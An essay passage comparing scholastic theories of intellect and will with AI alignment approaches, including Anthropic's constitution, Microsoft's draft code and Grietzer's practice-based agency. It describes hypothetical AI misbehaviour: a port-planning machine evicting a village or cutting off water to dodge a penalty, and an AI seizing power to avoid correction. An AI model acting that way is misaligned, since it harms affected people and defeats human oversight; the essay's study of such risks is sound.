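If intelligence itself improves values, larger models should behave better even when they have learned only skills, and bad training should affect them less. But if intelligence mainly makes training more effective, larger models should behave better after good training and worse after bad training. If nearly all developers trained for good conduct, larger models would tend to behave better in either case.

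The laboratory would have to keep the instructions, tools and tasks the same for all nine models, score moral knowledge and conduct separately, and check whether the larger models recognised the tests more often. Takemoto considers fully controlled experiments impractical at the scale of today's largest models, but smaller experiments could still show which pattern holds over a limited range.

Even in this design, all nine models would have learned from human writing, which is full of moral opinions, and a larger model might absorb more of them. Filtering out explicit discussions of ethics would not solve this problem, because novels, news reports and court judgments also convey what people value. A model trained on none of these would probably be less capable too. So a good result would show what happens when intelligence grows by learning from people, and might not apply to a mind that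 became intelligent in some other way.

### Whether people expect intelligent machines to be moral

Myers and Everett mainly examine what the public believes about capability and values. They ran nine studies with 3,895 participants in total. In several, people read about either a man called Tom or a system called OmegaAI, and then rated his or its intelligence, morality, trustworthiness and danger.

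In the later studies, the researchers defined intelligence for participants much as Bostrom does, as skill in achieving whatever goals one has. They also separated moral competence, such as knowing moral norms and predicting harm, from moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid harming them.

One study told participants about a breakthrough that raised Tom or OmegaAI from very low to superhuman intelligence. Participants then rated both as much more morally competent, which is reasonable if intelligence helps in learning people's norms. But they also expected both to be more morally motivated, with ratings on a seven-point scale rising by about 1.8 points for OmegaAI and 0.8 for Tom. Trust in OmegaAI also rose, while trust in Tom barely changed.

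In the last study, which asked directly what the breakthrough would change, participants expected OmegaAI to become both more trustworthy and more dangerous, so they did not conclude that a smarter machine must be safe. These expectations can be consistent, since someone can trust a surgeon's intentions and still know that she could do more damage than a person without her skills.

Participants may also have assumed that anyone who could build such a machine would take care to make it safe. Myers and Everett accept that the participants' judgements might be roughly right at present, but say this would be for the wrong reason. If competition led a company to spend less on safety training, its next model could be more intelligent and less trustworthy, and people who judged it by its intelligence would trust it more. Companies may encourage this mistake by advertising intelligence and alignment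 together, as OpenAI did when it introduced GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model".

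## Which positions on AI values each thinker supports

Aquinas, Scotus and Ockham each give a different reason to doubt that intelligence and good values come together, an assumption someone might form from reading OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra. None of the three wrote about intelligent machines, but several religious writers have applied Aquinas's ideas to AI. The comparisons of Scotus and Ockham with positions on AI are inferences from their theories, as are the comparisons with Aquinas unless another writer is named.

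### Aquinas and a good starting point

Aquinas supports the hope that intelligence improves values, but only for an agent naturally inclined to the good. Better understanding can show such an agent where it has gone wrong, and it already has a motive to correct the mistake. An agent without that inclination can only be clever, as a robber can be. A developer who accepted this view would try to give a machine sound basic concerns first, and only then expect more intelligence to improve its conduct.

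A forum post, *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, makes a similar claim in secular terms. It accepts that the orthogonality thesis may be true in the abstract, but calls it almost certainly wrong as a prediction about a superintelligence descended from today's language models. It argues that such a system would have the deep structure of human values built in, so developers would not need to impose those values from outside.

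The comparison breaks down because the good conduct of language models is much more fragile than the inclination to the good that Aquinas described. He thought that nothing with a will could lose this inclination, and that even the demons keep it. Human values may be built into language models in some sense, but further training can apparently override them, as it did when Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on flawed code.

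### The archer and the arrow

Aquinas also described things that pursue an end without having a will. In the *Summa* (I-II, question 1, article 2), he says that a rational being directs itself towards its end, whereas a thing without reason needs something else to direct it, as an arrow needs an archer.

If a machine has no intellect in Aquinas's sense, this image suggests that its ends come from its makers. Greater capability would then be like a stronger bow, which sends the arrow further without changing the target. To find out whether the port machine will spare the village, people should look at what its engineers aimed it at, not how well it plans.

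But an archer picks a target and shoots at it, while the developers of a language model choose data and rewards, which may produce a habit that none of them wanted. An arrow that misses stays where it lands, whereas a port machine with the wrong goal could keep making new plans until it achieved that goal. The image therefore works better for deciding who is responsible for a machine's conduct than for predicting that conduct.

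### Scotus and a second motive

Scotus imagined an angel that wants only its own advantage, and his example supports the view that an agent with one motive stays single-minded however clever it becomes. He thought restraint requires another motive, the affection for justice. His account favours building a second motive into a machine to limit how it pursues the first. The port machine, for example, might have a standing concern for people's homes as well as its goal of moving containers.

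Adding a second motive is harder than it sounds. Suppose the engineers give each plan one point per container and subtract 1,000 points for every person it evicts. The machine still maximises a single total, so it will clear a village of 200 people whenever doing so gains more than 200,000 containers. It may also look for ways to make the villagers leave that do not count as eviction, such as cutting off their water, and a more intelligent machine will probably find more of them.

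Scotus would still call this machine a nature and not a will. In his account, an agent with a will can hold back from what it wants, and no scoring rule gives a machine that power. The will's affection for justice is also directed towards what is good in itself, while the machine's second concern is directed towards whatever its engineers managed to describe. Even so, the villagers would be safer if the machine had a well-designed second concern than if it cared only about containers.

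### Ockham and the use of authority

Ockham held that a person can judge correctly what to do and still choose the opposite. If knowing what is right never guarantees choosing it, it would be unwise to rely on an AI's moral understanding. His view therefore favours giving an AI commands and keeping the authority to overrule it.

But commands have the same weakness, because an agent that can knowingly refuse its duty can also knowingly refuse an order. Ockham's theory therefore gives better support to safeguards that work whatever the agent decides, such as a switch that lets the harbour staff cut the machine's power. He similarly explained the reliability of the blessed in heaven by what God does to their wills, not by anything they know.

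His idea of an open will also conflicts with the assumption that a superintelligence would keep a fixed goal. If the port machine had such a will, it might lose interest in containers tomorrow without learning anything new, but a machine that had always protected the village might turn against it just as suddenly.

Ockham's view of God's authority does not apply to AI companies either. He thought that right reason tells everyone to obey God, and that God's command can make an act right. A developer's order does not make a cruel act right. A person can want AI systems to obey human instructions as a precaution without believing that those instructions determine what is good.

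### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values it wants its Claude models to have and which it uses in training them. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write there that they generally prefer cultivating good values and judgement to imposing strict rules. By good values they mean real care for others and the practical wisdom to act on it well. This is close to Aquinas's view that moral virtue and prudence need each other.

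They trace most foreseeable failures of AI models to harmful values, limited knowledge, or a lack of the wisdom needed to turn good values and knowledge into good actions. These causes correspond fairly well to malice, ignorance, and a lack of prudence, respectively, in Aquinas.

Askell and colleagues also explain the rules they do impose, because they want Claude to understand the reasons and ideally agree with them. This looks like an appeal to the intellect to move the will, but they also argue from how training works. If developers train a model to recommend professional help whenever a user raises an emotional subject, even when this would not help the user, the model might learn more generally to put protecting itself ahead of the needs of the people it talks to. *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's introduction to the document, says that explaining the company's intentions makes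 training more likely to cultivate good values.

This could be true even if Claude has nothing that Aquinas would call a will. The experiment with flawed code gives it some indirect support, since training GPT-4o on the same code did little harm to its conduct when the user in the examples had requested the code for a class. So the apparent reason for a behaviour can affect what a model learns from it.

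When safety and ethics conflict, however, Askell and colleagues want Claude generally to put safety first. By safety they mean not undermining appropriate human oversight, such as an authorised person's instruction to stop. This does not require blind obedience, even to Anthropic. They argue that training is still far from perfect, so a version of Claude could have harmful values or mistaken views, and people need to be able to find and correct them. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* quotes the constitution on the worry that "our efforts to give Claude good enough ethical values will fail".

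Askell and colleagues ask Claude not to undermine oversight even when it is confident in its own reasoning. Aquinas offers a good reason for this precaution. He thought that a disordered desire distorts a person's judgement, so someone with bad values may feel certain of being right.

Askell and colleagues also argue that a good person in Claude's position would accept this arrangement. But this argument should work best on a model with good values, and the safeguard matters most when a model's values are bad. A model that cared only about finishing its task could follow every step of the argument and be unmoved. They recognise this problem, since they say that the disposition to be safe must survive flaws in Claude's values. Training therefore has to produce this disposition directly, as a motive that does not depend on the others. Their approach is closer to Scotus's than to Aquinas's in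 this respect. But Scotus's restraining motive is a love of justice, whereas Anthropic ranks the restraint above Claude's own view of what is ethical.

### Microsoft's draft code

In September 2026, Microsoft released a 37-page draft code of conduct meant to guide the development of its models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for the company's future models (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*).

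Revell reports that the draft aims to keep the development of superintelligence under meaningful human control. This emphasis on control is close to Ockham's reliance on authority, and it faces the problem that his theory raises for commands, because a document about human control protects people only if training produces models that accept that control. Anthropic has the same problem. The two companies' approaches are closer than a contrast between Aquinas and Ockham would suggest, because Anthropic also wants Claude to give human oversight priority.

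Microsoft also wants to limit what its systems are for. Microsoft AI's earlier statement, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, describes systems that work on particular problems, tend to keep to one field and do not have a high degree of autonomy. Aquinas would have called this kind of ability an art, like carpentry, and other people can decide what a carpenter's table is for. But limiting a system to one field is not enough to make it safe. The port machine has only one job, and its plan for doing that job well includes clearing the village. The limits on its autonomy would have to keep it from carrying out such a plan.

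### An AI that follows practices instead of goals

In *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, February 2026), Peli Grietzer argues that rational people do not have final goals and that rational AIs should not either. On this view, people act rationally by taking part in practices, such as mathematics or friendship, that have their own standards of excellence. A mathematician promotes good mathematics mainly by doing good mathematics, not by bribing journal editors to publish theorems she likes. Grietzer calls this promoting *x* "*x*-ingly". The essay treats virtues such as kindness and honesty as practices that apply to everything an agent does.

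The proposal for honesty, for example, can be written as follows. An agent gives each possible action *a* the score

V(a) = f(h(a)) + g(E[H | a]),

where h(a) is how honest the action is and E[H | a] is how much honesty the agent expects in its own later actions if it does *a*. Both f and g have upper limits, and the limit on g is lower.

Suppose f runs from 0 to 10 and g from 0 to 3. An outright lie scores 0 on f, so its total cannot exceed 3, however much honesty it would make possible later. An honest answer that scores 9 on f will always beat it. The agent would still accept a slightly lower score on f for a higher score on g, preferring an action that scores 8 + 3 to one that scores 9 + 1.

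Grietzer uses this structure to address a problem with corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it. An AI with the goal of being as corrigible as possible over its lifetime might seize power to stop anyone from making it less corrigible. An AI with only a rule against resisting correction might find a way around the rule. An AI that valued corrigibility as a practice would try to remain corrigible without deceiving or overpowering people.

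The proposal depends on what Grietzer calls a material efficacy condition, which is that in ordinary circumstances there are kind ways of promoting kindness that work about as well as ruthless ones. If so, kind actions tend to succeed, and their success reinforces the habit of kindness. This is plausible for people who have to live with one another, but less clear for a machine powerful enough to succeed without anyone's cooperation. Under the formula, such a machine should still act kindly, but the argument that kindness sustains itself would be much weaker.

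Grietzer also admits that devotion to one practice does not protect people outside it. An AI that gave excellent marriage counselling to a couple on Mars might take the Earth apart for the computing power to counsel them better. Similarly, the port machine might regard clearing the village as excellent port management. Grietzer answers that general virtues such as kindness and respect have to govern every particular practice. Developers would still have to train those virtues into the machine and find a way to rate kindness that a clever system could not exploit.

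Despite its title, the essay does not refute the orthogonality thesis, since Grietzer accepts that agents that simply maximise a goal may also be a natural type. It draws on Aristotle and the modern philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. Aquinas would have agreed that a good aim does not excuse dishonest means, but he thought everyone has a final end. In one way the proposal is more like Scotus's theory, because the agent's concern for acting well in the present limits how it pursues a good it also wants.

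### Whether a real intelligence would be good

Some religious writers go further than Aquinas and hold that true intelligence brings goodness with it. In the talk *Playing God*, Redding (2024), director of the Christian Transhumanist Association, says that Catholic and Orthodox theology reject the orthogonality thesis. He quotes the theologian David Bentley Hart, who holds that the better a rational will knows the good, the more it longs for it. Redding concludes that "intelligence itself is alignment".

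Redding sees that Satan is a problem for this view. He replies that Satan is not a superintelligence but something more like a parasite or a virus. In Dante's *Inferno*, for example, Satan is a monster whose beating wings freeze the ice that traps him.

Redding's reply leaves out much of the tradition he appeals to. Aquinas, for example, held that the fallen angels kept all their natural knowledge. Redding could say that they lack intelligence in his sense because they are not aligned with God, but then intelligence brings goodness only by his definition. On his own account, Satan does enormous harm without being intelligent, so a machine might too.

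His practical advice is more useful. He thinks that values written directly into an AI would disappear after a few generations of change, and that people should instead build relationships with AIs based on reason, communication and trust. This advice does not depend on his view of intelligence, and it would matter less if a sufficiently intelligent AI were bound to become good however people treated it.

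Gonçalo Costa, in *Mind-like Machinery and Godlike Mind*, blames the fear of AI on voluntarism. He writes as a follower of Aquinas and argues that films such as *The Terminator* give machines a blind will that uses intelligence only as a tool. He thinks matter could never have a real intellect. But he argues that if a machine did have one greater than ours, it would see even more clearly than we do that exterminating humanity is evil, and so would never do it.

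Costa traces this error to the late Middle Ages and follows it through Descartes, Hobbes and Nietzsche. But it describes Scotus and Ockham poorly, since both thought the will needs the intellect to present its options. It sounds more like Hume's view that reason serves desires it did not produce. The orthogonality thesis also does not require any theory of the will, since it would apply equally to a machine without a will.

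Costa also claims more for the intellect than Aquinas did. He says that the will follows the intellect's judgement as long as passion does not dominate us. But Aquinas held that the fallen angels had no passions and still chose evil. Costa is reassured by his view that a real artificial intellect could never exist and would be harmless if it did. But this reassurance does not cover the only kind of machine he thinks people can build, one that calculates very well and has no grasp of the good.

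### Whether an AI has an intellect or a will

The most basic objection to all these comparisons is that an AI has neither an intellect nor a will in the scholastic sense. In *Contradictions in Natural and in Artificial Intelligence*, a talk to the Pontifical Academy of St. Thomas Aquinas, Pakaluk (2026) argues that AI understands nothing and only predicts the speech of people who do understand.

Pakaluk's evidence is that contradictions do not affect an AI the way they can affect a person. Someone who discovers a contradiction in a belief that matters to her may feel ashamed and spend months or years working out what to think. How she responds can change her character. He says an AI will affirm a contradiction if a user's request calls for it, and nothing in the AI requires it to avoid one.

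This bears on whether greater intelligence leads an agent to revise its final goals. If Pakaluk is right, AI systems lack one of the ways in which thinking improves people. A company could tell the port machine that its plan conflicts with everything it has said about justice, and the machine might produce an apology without changing the plan. But his test does not show that a system lacks understanding. People also affirm contradictions on request, as when they act in a play, and a machine could avoid every contradiction without understanding anything.

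Pakaluk adds that AI has no purpose by nature, that no one has given it the purpose of seeking truth, and that its only goal is the operational one of predicting the next piece of text. The first claim fits Aquinas's image of the arrow. The other two are doubtful, because developers also reward models for good answers, and Anthropic explicitly tries to make Claude honest. People have to test whether these efforts succeed.

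In *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who advises the Vatican on AI, starts from a view of AI similar to Costa's but reaches a very different conclusion. He holds that wisdom and moral reasoning belong to the soul and that no algorithm can have them. He therefore thinks AI must remain a tool, and that nobody should develop superintelligence without clear public consent and a broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable. His inference is more sensible than Costa's, because a machine's inability to grasp the good gives people more reason to control it rather than less reason to worry about it.

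One reader replied to Benanti that even if people have souls and AIs do not, nobody knows exactly what souls do, so lacking one sets no limit on what an AI might be able to do. This reply barely weakens Benanti's case for control, but it counts against anyone who feels safe because machines have no minds. *How political blinders hinder thought*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a related point about agency. AI systems produce highly variable outputs that people can influence, and that is enough to raise a real question of how to make harmful outputs less likely.

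The reply is right about risk, since the villagers lose their homes whether or not the machine has a will. But if AI systems have no will, as the objection holds, then Aquinas's natural inclination to the good, Scotus's affection for justice and Ockham's freedom to refuse do not literally apply to them. Aquinas's example of the arrow still applies, as does Scotus's account of natures, which always act in the same way under the same conditions. Both are reasons to examine the people who build the system and the conditions in which it runs.
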